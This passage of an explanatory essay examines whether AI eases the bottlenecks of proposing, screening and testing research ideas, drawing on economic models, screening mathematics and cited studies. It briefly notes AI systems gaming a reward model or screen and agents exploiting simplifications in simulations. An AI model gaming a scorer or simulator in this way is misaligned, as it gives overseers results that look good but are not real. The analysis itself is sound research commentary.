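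One side measures economic growth per researcher and the other measures patents per dollar, so each has to assume something about how its measure relates to ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents represent only some ideas, and that the others may have become harder to find. The mix of firms that patent has also changed. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 to 12 percent, so some of the rise in patents per dollar may come from a shift toward industries where patents are easier to get.

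Fort and colleagues answer that patents would predict growth less well if they had become less valuable. This answer is good for individual firms but weaker for the economy, because a patent can help its owner grow at a competitor's expense. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, found that technological rivalry rose sharply and research became obsolete faster, even as returns to research also rose sharply.

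The dispute affects what to expect from AI researchers. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding millions of AI researchers is exactly what the economy needs. If Fort and colleagues are right, the obstacles to growth are mostly outside research, perhaps in the slow spread of ideas from leading firms to others, and more ideas might not bring a boom.

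Neither measure shows how hard it is to judge a candidate idea, but the link between firms' patents and their growth gives one indirect clue. If firms had been getting worse at telling good ideas from bad ones, that link should have weakened, and it did not. However, the records end in 2021, before language models made candidate ideas easy to generate.

### Proposing and judging

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that AI can escape the burden of knowledge. Each generation of experts has to start from scratch, and training takes longer every time. An AI system can in principle draw on all human knowledge, and it does not have to relearn it when a generation retires. This should help it find analogies between distant fields, like the one Darwin drew from Malthus's work on population when he developed the theory of natural selection.

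These advantages lighten the burden for whoever proposes a combination, but someone still has to decide whether to rely on it. Anyone who decides by reasoning alone needs to understand every field the combination draws on. If AI proposes combinations of more distant fields, that person will have more to learn.

An older combination shows the difference. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) recounts how a fault in the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror blurred its first images. Scientists sharpened them with deconvolution algorithms, which work backward from a blurred image to the sharp one that probably produced it. Doctors later adopted the same algorithms for early screening.

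An AI system could have proposed using astronomers' deconvolution methods on breast X-rays just by noticing that astronomers and radiologists both look for faint specks in blurred images. Judging the idea takes much more knowledge. An expert in image processing would know that deconvolution can amplify noise until it looks like a real speck. A radiologist would know which specks suggest cancer and how a false alarm can harm the patient.

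Astronomers can measure a telescope's blur by looking at a star, because they know that a sharp image of it would be a point. Breast tissue contains no such points, and the blur may differ between patients. Both experts might miss this problem, because the astronomer might not realize that it matters and the radiologist might not know to ask about it.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the demands on judges grow quickly as ideas combine more fields. If knowledge is divided into 100 fields and each judge can master two, it takes 4,950 judges to cover every pair of fields. Covering every combination of three fields takes 161,700 judges, each of whom has mastered three.

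Teams are a far more efficient solution. With one specialist per field, 100 people can cover every combination of 100 fields, but each judgment takes several of them, so they can judge fewer candidates when each one combines more fields. If each specialist can take part in one judgment a week, the group can judge 100 candidates a week that stay within one field, 50 that combine two, or 20 that combine five. The time specialists spend explaining their fields to each other would lower the last two figures further.

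### Whether AI can teach or replace the judge

A good test can spare the judge some of this learning, mostly about the field an idea comes from rather than the field where it will be used. Researchers could run the sharpening algorithm on old X-rays of patients whose later diagnoses they know, then count the cancers it helps to find and the false alarms it causes. Anyone could read the result without understanding deconvolution. The researchers would still need to know enough radiology to choose representative patients and decide how many false alarms are too many.

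AI can also teach. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that language models make it easier to translate between fields by putting specialized knowledge into a common form. A radiologist could ask for an explanation of deconvolution in terms of X-rays, with examples, and keep asking until it made sense. Ghafouri expects this to produce new combinations only if people actively select and question what the models give them. He worries that they will defer to the models instead, because people tend to mistake fluent writing for accurate writing. Another risk is that a judge who learns about deconvolution from the system that suggested using it may pick up any misunderstanding behind the suggestion.

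The more radical reply is that AI can do the judging itself. A system with enough knowledge of astronomy and radiology to connect them may also have enough to find flaws in the connection. It could detect the problem with the missing points of light, which two human specialists might miss, without the specialists having to meet. If so, AI reduces the burden of knowledge for both proposing and judging ideas, and the calculation about the 100 specialists no longer applies.

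How far this works probably depends on what the judgment requires. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *AI in Science*, treat human judgment as indispensable for weighing trade-offs, understanding context and finding the best explanation of odd results, particularly where data are sparse. This is an assumption of their model, and better AI could make it out of date. But data on a distant combination are usually sparse, because few people have tried anything like it. Experts also know things that are missing from the written record. They learned them on the job, often in the kind of junior post that Ide (2025) warns AI may make scarcer, in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*.

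There is some evidence from drug development that the judge's knowledge still matters. Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2024 in which AI sped up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and in firms that knew the field well enough to filter out false positives. The tools in those studies were less capable than today's, so the results may understate what AI can now judge alone.

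Using a second AI system as a judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose one in five of the distant combinations the first system proposes is wrong, and the judge catches 90 percent of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none of them, 2 percent of all proposals are errors that get through. If it shares half and catches none of those, the figure is 11 percent. Adding more judges of the same kind would not bring it below 10 percent, because they would all miss the shared errors.

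### Does AI make research broader?

The largest study of how AI affects the breadth of research found that science as a whole has become slightly narrower. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao and colleagues analyzed natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Bazzichi and colleagues report that, in this study, scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63 percent. If AI mainly relieved the burden of knowledge, researchers who use it should instead be moving into more distant fields.

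The first number compares two groups of people, and productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The second number is much smaller. The period also includes decades of older AI methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of language models. A plausible reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws researchers toward well-explored subjects. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

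AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein (2026), also cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, compared proteins whose structure was already available with those for which AlphaFold2 provided the first structural information. Basic research on the second group increased relative to the first. AlphaFold2 gave researchers information they could use to judge ideas about neglected proteins, rather than more ideas. This may be why it broadened their work, but one tool is too little evidence to be sure.

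Economic models can produce either result. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), Gans studies AI that interpolates, filling gaps between things people already know. He distinguishes AI that helps scientists from AI that helps the decision-makers who use their findings. The first kind encourages scientists to consolidate existing fields because it makes work there easier.

The second kind affects how far scientists venture from what is known. According to Gans, better AI at first changes nothing, then makes research less novel, and finally makes it more novel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scientist would normally work at a distance of 3 from existing knowledge. If the AI can bridge a gap of only 1, the scientist ignores it. If it can bridge 2.5, the scientist may pull back to 2.5 so that the AI can make the finding more useful. Once it can bridge 5, the scientist does better by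 going further than 3.

Bazzichi and colleagues get a different order in a model of competing firms. They vary the share of research tasks that AI performs, whereas Gans varies what the AI can do. Each firm chooses the distance between the ideas it combines. A more distant combination succeeds less often but brings a larger improvement, and the successful firm enjoys a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it. Distant combinations also open up more opportunities for rivals, which shortens the monopoly. A firm therefore extends its reach until, for one more small step,

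gain in quality = loss in success rate + loss in monopoly value

with each term measured as a percentage. AI reduces the loss in success rate, which favors distant combinations. But it also makes research cheaper and faster for everyone, so more rivals enter and monopolies end sooner. Under certain conditions, the first effect is stronger at low levels of automation and the second at high levels.

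They simulate two cases. In the second, distant combinations help rivals more and crowding slows research less than in the first. Solving their equations for each case gives the following distances, in the model's units.

| Case | Almost no automation | At the peak | Almost full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.19, with 80 percent of tasks automated | 0.19 |
| Stronger competition | 0.10 | 0.15, with 25 percent automated | 0.04 |

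In the baseline, the decline after the peak is only about 1 percent, too small to show in the table. With stronger competition, firms end up combining ideas that are much closer together than those they combined without AI. Knowledge growth still speeds up at first, because small innovations arrive more often, but it peaks when about 70 percent of tasks are automated. If distant combinations opened up no more opportunities than near ones, automation would never reduce the distance between the ideas firms combine.

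The increase in distance depends on the assumption that AI raises the success rate of distant combinations by a larger percentage than that of near ones. A success in this model is a finished innovation, so the assumption covers judging combinations as well as proposing them. If AI made distant combinations easy to propose but no easier to judge, so that their success rate rose by no larger a percentage than that of near ones, only the effects of competition would remain. Firms in the model would then start choosing closer combinations as soon as they began to automate.

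## Screening a larger pool of ideas with an imperfect ranking

AI can propose more candidates than a laboratory can test. It would solve much of this problem if it could also choose well enough which ones to test. How much it can help depends on how accurate its ranking is and what kinds of mistakes the ranking contains.

### Testing down a ranked list

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal and colleagues model the search for a single success, such as a drug molecule that binds to a particular protein. A prediction model, which can be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success q. (In the growth models above, q stood for the cost of a useful idea.) Every test costs the same amount c, measured as a fraction of what a success is worth. The best strategy is to test candidates in descending order of q and stop at the first success.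 The search should also end if q falls below c, because the next test would cost more than its expected return.

Number the candidates by rank, and let z be the last one worth testing. The search fails only if every test fails, so

chance of success = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_z)

The first test always takes place, the second only if the first fails, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

expected number of tests = 1 + (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) + …

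with one term for each of the z candidates. Expected profit is the chance of success minus c times the expected number of tests.

Suppose a success is worth $100 million, a test costs $5 million, and a pool of ten candidates contains 0.6 successes on average. A better ranking can move the successes toward the top of the list, but it can't add any to the pool.

| Ranking | Most tests worth running | Chance of success | Expected number of tests | Expected profit |
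|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: every candidate has a 6 percent chance | 10 | 46 percent | 7.7 | $8 million |
| Fair: 30, 12 and 6 percent, the rest below 5 | 3 | 42 percent | 2.3 | $31 million |
| Good: 40, 10 and 5 percent, the rest below 5 | 3 | 49 percent | 2.1 | $38 million |

Both rankings make the search shorter and more profitable. The fair ranking also makes success slightly less likely, because the firm stops after three tests and never tries seven candidates that might have worked. Agrawal and colleagues show that success, speed and profit all improve if the firm keeps the same limit on tests and the new ranking raises the cumulative chance of success at every point up to that limit.

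In this example, ranking reduces the demand for tests. But if each test cost $10 million, the firm would run no tests without a ranking and two with either ranking. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), using an earlier model in *Superhuman Science*, found that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. Better screening could therefore reduce laboratories' work in fields where tests are cheap and increase it in fields where testing unranked ideas was never profitable.

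When successes differ in value, the firm should favor long shots. A 50 percent chance of $20 million and a 10 percent chance of $100 million are both worth $10 million on average, but the firm should test the second one first. If the long shot succeeds, the firm has the larger prize, and if it fails, it can still test the safer candidate. Weitzman showed in 1979 that the general rule is to rank candidates by v − c/q, where v is the value of a success, c is the cost of a test and q is the chance of success. If each test costs $5 million, the safer candidate scores 10 and the long shot 50. A screen that ranks candidates only by their chance of success would put these two in the wrong order.

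### Slow tests in batches, fast tests in sequence

Testing one candidate at a time saves money because the firm can stop as soon as something works, but it takes longer. If each test in the example takes a year, working through the unranked pool takes nearly eight years on average, while testing a batch at once takes one year.

However, the firm has to pay for the whole batch even if the first candidate works. A fourth candidate from the unranked pool would matter only if the other three failed, so it adds 0.94³ × 6, or 4.98, percentage points to the chance of success. That increase is worth slightly less than the $5 million cost of the test. The firm should therefore test only three candidates at once, which gives it a 17 percent chance of success.

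Faster tests help most when the firm runs them in sequence, because it then saves time on every test instead of once per batch. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that two arrangements make sense: slow tests in parallel and fast tests in sequence. They think fast tests in sequence may be better for society. But switching to them requires reorganizing the work as well as speeding up the tests, so research can get stuck with slow tests in parallel. Robotic laboratories are one attempt to make the switch.

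Screening and testing are complements in this model, so improving either one raises the return on the other. A better ranking makes each test more likely to succeed, which justifies building more testing capacity. Test results also provide data for improving the ranking, as long as somebody records the failures. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the results of failed experiments often stay in private notebooks.

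Agrawal and colleagues' later chapter, *AI in Science*, uses a simpler formula that multiplies together the productivity of generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. Doubling any one factor doubles the total, however low the others are. This bottleneck is much milder than the one in the two-stage pipeline, where extra ideas added nothing once the laboratory was full.

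### How much a noisy ranking can find

The model of ranked search assumes that the predicted probabilities are right. To see what errors do, suppose that the true quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the average idea. A screen gives each idea a score, also normally distributed, which has correlation r with quality. A perfect screen has r = 1 and a useless one has r = 0. Quality then splits into two parts:

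quality = r × score + a part unrelated to the score

Picking the idea with the highest score does nothing to the second part, which is zero on average. So

expected quality of the top-scored idea = r × m(K)

where K is the number of ideas and m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is about 2.51 for 100 ideas and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Correlation r | 100 ideas | 10,000 ideas | 1 million ideas |
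|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 2.31 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 3.85 | 4.86 |

At r = 0.3, enlarging the pool from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises the expected quality of the chosen idea from 0.75 to 1.16. Doubling r to 0.6 while keeping the pool at 100 raises it to 1.50. A laboratory would need more than two million ideas to reach 1.50 at r = 0.3. As in the two-stage pipeline, extra ideas improve the choice more when the screen is better. The hundredfold increase adds 0.40 at r = 0.3 and 0.81 at r = 0.6.

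Testing can make up for many of the errors in a poor ranking. Suppose r is 0.3 and the laboratory tests the ten top-scored ideas, learns their true quality and keeps the best. The expected result is about 2.0 from a pool of 100 and about 2.5 from a pool of 10,000. Testing ten ideas picked at random would give about 1.5, so even a weak screen is worth having. But with either pool, the ten tests add more to the expected result than the hundredfold increase in ideas does.

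The formula assumes that the ideas are independent. If 10,000 proposals contain only 100 different ideas, the maximum falls back to 2.51. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues explain in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) that separate sessions with language models tend to produce similar ideas because they all draw on the same training. Asking a model to answer as a particular person, such as a software engineer who collects stamps, can make the ideas more varied.

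There is some evidence that generating more ideas does not solve this problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the research that human communities later pursued in four areas, including code generation and automated research. Even populations with up to 17 times as many agents scored well below the human level. The agents were better at finding the directions a community works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. But the benchmark measures resemblance to human research, so it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody has tried.

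A larger pool can also make the screening less accurate. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people with too many ideas to evaluate use rules of thumb that tend to count against novel ideas. They also warn that fluent AI writing raises an idea's score regardless of how good the idea is. If going from 100 ideas to 10,000 lowered r from 0.3 to below 0.195, the chosen idea would be worse on average than one chosen from the smaller pool. De Freitas and colleagues suggest rewriting all ideas in a common format before scoring them, and hiding who or what proposed them.

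### When the highest score is a mistake

Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless, because huge ones almost never occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study other kinds of error. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) They write the score as the true quality V plus an independent error X, and calculate the average quality of everything that scores above a threshold t.

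The effect of raising the threshold depends on the tails of the distributions of quality and error. If large errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a normal distribution, the average quality of the selected candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of the selected candidates eventually falls back to that of the whole pool, so very strict selection is no better than choosing at random.

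Suppose, for example, that a program measures the quality of ideas perfectly, except that for one idea in a thousand a glitch adds between 10 and 1,000 points. A pool of 100 ideas probably contains no glitches, so the top-scored idea has an expected quality of about 2.3. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten, and the idea with the largest glitch almost always ranks first. Its expected quality is close to zero, so the screen has lost nearly all its value.

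Capping the scores at 3 would help. About 13 excellent ideas would then tie with about ten glitches, and a random choice among them would have an expected quality of about 1.9. Running a few tests would work even better.

If idea quality has a heavier tail than scoring error, as in growth models that use the Pareto distribution, a very high score probably belongs to a very good idea. The value of a huge pool therefore depends on whether exceptional ideas are more common than exceptional scoring errors, which nobody knows for most fields.

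Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, which are programs that score text when developers train chatbots. They scored 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. This is mildly reassuring, but the models were small and scored ordinary text, not research proposals. The proofs also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. And a system that learns to write proposals that score well on the screen will find its errors much faster than random draws would, even without intending to deceive.

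### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared research ideas from 49 human experts with ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas were in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The 79 researchers who reviewed them didn't know which ideas came from the AI, and they rated the AI ideas as more novel. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent had produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers therefore saw only AI ideas that had already passed a screen.

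Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had people carry out some of these ideas. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers could change details but not the core method, and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers blind. The table compares average scores, from 1 to 10, for the same ideas before and after the experiments.

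| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores fell significantly more, and they finished behind on all of them. The human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, since it rests on only 43 projects.

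Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an idea would be worth publishing "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterward, they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Some AI ideas were impractical in ways that reviewers had missed. One idea needed data that did not exist, and six relied on people to judge the results, so the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the finding.

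Si and colleagues also calculated how well the early scores predicted the later ones, which is close to measuring r. For overall scores, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. These estimates are very imprecise because there were so few projects, with 95 percent ranges of about −0.5 to 0.3 for the AI ideas and −0.3 to 0.6 for the human ones. The AI agent's tournament had probably already removed the worst ideas, which makes skill in a further screen harder to detect, and the final reviews were noisy. Even so, the early reviewers were experts reading proposals in their own field, and there is little sign that they could tell which ones would turn out well.

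The ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting, which is wording instructions to language models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how good AI ideas are now. The difficulty of judging untested ideas is less likely to have changed, since the human ideas were hard to judge too.

### What automated systems yield

Some AI systems now carry out their own ideas. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Jr. AI Scientist, that starts from a published paper and its code, proposes an improvement, and runs experiments until it beats the paper's results. It needed about ten ideas for each success. Miyai and colleagues cite a much lower yield for another system, DeepScientist, which had about 21 successes from some 5,000 ideas, or about one in 240.

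Under the rule for ranked search, a typical idea is worth testing at DeepScientist's success rate only if the value of a success is at least 240 times the cost of a test. At Jr. AI Scientist's success rate, the threshold is ten times the cost.

The two yields are not directly comparable because the systems define and pursue success differently. Jr. AI Scientist gets up to 50 rounds to improve on its first version and stops as soon as one beats the original paper. This gives each idea a good chance, but it also makes false successes more likely. If a method that is no better than the original has a 2 percent chance of looking better in any one round, it has a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 independent rounds. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, warn that the results of such systems may come from picking the best of many attempts afterward.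 They examined 24 systems and found that only 38 percent had any reported check on whether their findings were new.

A looser definition of success gives far higher yields. *DeepQuest* (2026) describes a system for research on Alzheimer's disease that produced a scientific finding in 40 of 42 tasks, where a finding could be a possible discovery, an extension of known work or, in principle, a rediscovery. The paper also includes a small test of screening. OpenAI's Codex, working on the same hypotheses, succeeded on 33 of the 42 and on nine of the ten that DeepQuest ranked highest. Anthropic's Claude Code succeeded on 32 of the 42 and on eight of the top ten. More than three quarters of the hypotheses succeeded without any screening, so the ranking could improve the results only a little. Compared with picking ten hypotheses at random, it added about one success for Codex and less than half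 of one for Claude Code.

### Training a model to rank ideas

A language model might rank ideas better if it learned from the results of earlier ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests this by training models to predict which of two ideas with the same goal will do better on a benchmark. After this training, models with only 8 billion parameters could outperform the far larger leading models. They also showed some skill outside language research.

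Accuracy on pairs can be converted into r. If quality and score are normally distributed, the chance that the better of two random ideas gets the higher score is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A screen that is right 60 percent of the time has an r of about 0.31, and one that is right 70 percent of the time has an r of about 0.59. So an improvement of ten percentage points, which may sound modest, nearly doubles the quality of the idea chosen from a pool of any size.

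This kind of training needs many past ideas with known results. Machine learning has them because its researchers publish scores on shared benchmarks. In fields without such scores, developers can use journal decisions. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes models trained on publication records in eight fields to sort short research pitches into four tiers of prestige. In management, the one field with a human comparison, the models did better than both the majority vote of experts and leading reasoning models.

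These models predict where a paper will appear, not whether its idea is right or useful. De Freitas and colleagues warn that a model trained on past selection decisions will repeat the selectors' biases on a larger scale, and they recommend training on how products did after launch. General-purpose models have their own biases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews of papers focus too much on technical validity and give less weight to novelty than expert reviews do. A laboratory that used such a model to screen for long shots would probably discard many of them.

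### Weak ideas in AI-written economics papers

All of this assumes that AI has already made good ideas plentiful and that the hard part is finding them. Li (2026) disagrees in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, which compares 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 recent papers by people in two leading journals. The AI papers came from a University of Zurich project in which language models choose a question, collect data, analyze it and write up the result.

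To judge the ideas separately from their execution, Li had a language model summarize each paper in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two models trained on publication decisions then estimated the chance that each idea was exceptional. The average was 47.1 percent for the human papers and 16.5 percent for the AI papers. A third model graded the execution of the full papers, giving the human papers 4.38 out of 5 and the AI papers 3.84.

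Li found a gap of 2.23 standard deviations in ideas and 0.90 in execution, so ideas made up about 71 percent of their sum. The AI papers matched the human ones in checking whether results survived changes in method, and were furthest behind in explaining why an effect occurred. Only seven of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution.

If Li is right, generating ideas is still a bottleneck in economics, because AI produces many candidates but few worth pursuing. However, two models trained mainly on management research graded the ideas, without any human graders. Their absolute scores differed widely, with one giving the AI papers an average 31 percent chance of being exceptional and the other 2 percent. The models were also trained to recognize ideas that prestigious journals publish, and all the human papers came from such journals.

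The comparison also mixes generation with screening. The human papers had passed screening by their authors, referees and editors, while the AI papers included everything the project produced. Selection alone can create a gap of this size. If a journal accepted exactly the best 5 percent of its submissions, the accepted papers would average 2.06 standard deviations above all submissions in quality. Real journals are much less accurate, so selection probably does not explain the whole gap, but we cannot tell from Li's figures how much is left unexplained.

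Taken at face value, a gap of 2.23 would be hard to close by generating more ideas and picking the best. With 10,000 ideas from the same source, the screen would need an r of about 0.58 to close it. More ideas from this source also might not be very different from each other. Li found that 74 percent of the AI papers, but only 24 percent of the human papers, used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in a group affected by a policy with changes in an unaffected group. The project looks for policy changes to study, which favors this method and excludes questions the method cannot answer. Running the project for longer would not reach those questions.

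## Testing ideas in laboratories, mathematics and software

Even after the best possible screening, someone still has to test the top candidates. A computer can check some mathematical proofs in minutes, while a drug trial takes years. The time needed for testing does more to determine where untested ideas accumulate than the cleverness of the AI that generates them.

### How much faster a project can go

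Suppose AI speeds up some stages of a project and leaves the others unchanged. Let f be the share of the project's time that the accelerated stages used to take, and let s be how many times faster they become. Then

speed-up of the whole project = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

If a fraction f of a project's time goes to work that can be sped up, the whole project can never become more than 1/(1 − f) times faster, however fast that work gets. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. For example, if reading, thinking and writing take 20 percent of a project's time, making them instantaneous makes the project only 1.25 times faster, so a ten-month project still takes eight months.

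| Share of time accelerated | Speed-up if those stages go 10 times faster | Speed-up if they become instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20 percent | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI is ten times faster than people, improving it further makes almost no difference in the top rows but still makes a large difference in the bottom row. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman uses 5 percent as an illustrative share for literature review and generating hypotheses, and argues that most biomedical research belongs near the top of such a table.

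The formula describes how long one project takes. A laboratory's total output can grow by more than the formula suggests, because researchers who spend less time writing can start extra projects while the furnaces run, until the furnaces are full. Better screening can also shorten the testing stage by reducing the number of tests.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions with the company's models and estimated how much AI could speed up discovery. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's current abilities and rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Under Amdahl's law, a 15-fold gain would require AI to take over work that makes up about 93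 percent of a project's time.

Across all fields, researchers spend 28.6 percent of their research time gathering data, excluding teaching, reviewing and similar duties. If every other research task became instantaneous but data gathering did not speed up, research would go at most 3.5 times faster. This is a rough guide, because the time shares come from a dataset built with a language model and AI can already do some of the data gathering online.

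### What scientists say about their backlogs

In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues looked for signs that testing is already slowing scientists down. They used about 15 million anonymized interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of 2,690 specialized scientific models such as AlphaFold, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

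In the first two sources, scientists use general models such as Gemini for analysis, coding and writing, and specialized ones for predictions, simulations and generating data. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use AI every day. The average saving is just under seven hours a week, though Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) notes that this includes only scientists who reported a net saving. They put most of the saved time back into research.

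Some of the time AI saves goes into checking what it produced. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checks, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. A quarter of a seven-hour saving is an hour and 45 minutes.

About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, about 25 percent said it had shrunk, and about a third reported neither.

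If slow tests are the cause, the problem should be worse in fields that rely on physical tests, and there is some sign that it is. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that physical experiments or data collection held up nearly a quarter of all respondents, but closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Some of the scientists whose backlog shrank may work in fields where AI can run the tests as well as suggest them.

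The survey is good evidence that many scientists feel they have more ideas than they can test, but weaker evidence that AI is responsible. A laboratory that proposes ten hypotheses a month and tests them all will develop a backlog if AI raises the number proposed to 30, but also if a budget cut lowers the number tested to five. American laboratories have had such cuts. To separate the two causes, researchers would need records of how many hypotheses each laboratory proposed and tested before and after it adopted AI.

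A growing backlog also doesn't show that good ideas are going untested. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects most are plausible enough to consider. Scientists may have started writing down ideas they would once have dismissed. About half of them also said AI encourages safer projects in their own work, so the backlog may contain many ideas that would yield little if tested. Hall points out that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent users of AI may be overrepresented.

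### Why laboratory and clinical tests are slow

Much of the delay in biomedical research comes from outside the experiment itself. Blekhman lists ethics approvals, legal agreements for sharing data, waiting lists for shared instruments, and grants that take 12 to 18 months from application to award. Breeding mice with the right genes also takes many months, and some diseases appear only once the mice are old.

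Tests have become much cheaper in some fields and much more expensive in others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), contrasts sequencing a human genome, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude, with drug development. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a trend known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backward). At that rate, an AI system that halved the cost would offset only about nine years of increases.

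Clinical trials are a major part of this cost, because they need enough patients to distinguish a real effect from luck. Suppose 30 percent of patients recover on the standard treatment, and a new drug raises this to 40 percent. A trial needs about 350 patients in each group, or 700 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If 7,000 patients volunteer each year, they can fill ten such trials, however many drugs AI proposes.

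More effective drugs would ease this limit. If a drug raised recovery to 50 percent, a trial would need only about 180 patients, and the same volunteers could fill nearly 40 trials. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI may also lead to more personalized treatments, each for a smaller group of patients. If the disease had ten equally common subtypes that needed different drugs, each subtype would have only 700 volunteers a year.

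Other limits on testing are ethical or biological. Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only if experts are unsure which treatment is better. A drug for a chronic disease may need years of follow-up, and a test of a drought-resistant crop takes at least one growing season, preferably in several climates.

Researchers can avoid some tests by using existing data or simulations, but neither fully replaces them. In hospital records, a drug might appear to extend patients' lives only because doctors prescribe it to healthier patients. Simulations let researchers intervene and see what happens, but they simplify the real process, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that work only because of the simplification. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to filter candidates before real tests.

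### What robotic laboratories have achieved

Robots have made some tests far faster. Berkeley's A-Lab, whose early claims of new compounds drew criticism, now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* When a rack jams at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who tries to fix it remotely. At the drug company Recursion, robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, treating cells in tiny wells and photographing the results.

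AI can also direct the robots. In a joint project, an OpenAI agent chose experiments for the robotic laboratory of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find cheaper ways of making protein without growing living cells. After several rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the system had brought the production cost 40 percent below a published benchmark.

These successes involve small, standardized experiments that robots can repeat thousands of times. James Zou of Stanford, who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that real automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also expensive, and Google DeepMind notes that automation cannot make cells grow faster. Recursion has several drug candidates in clinical trials, where it has to wait for patients as other companies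 do.

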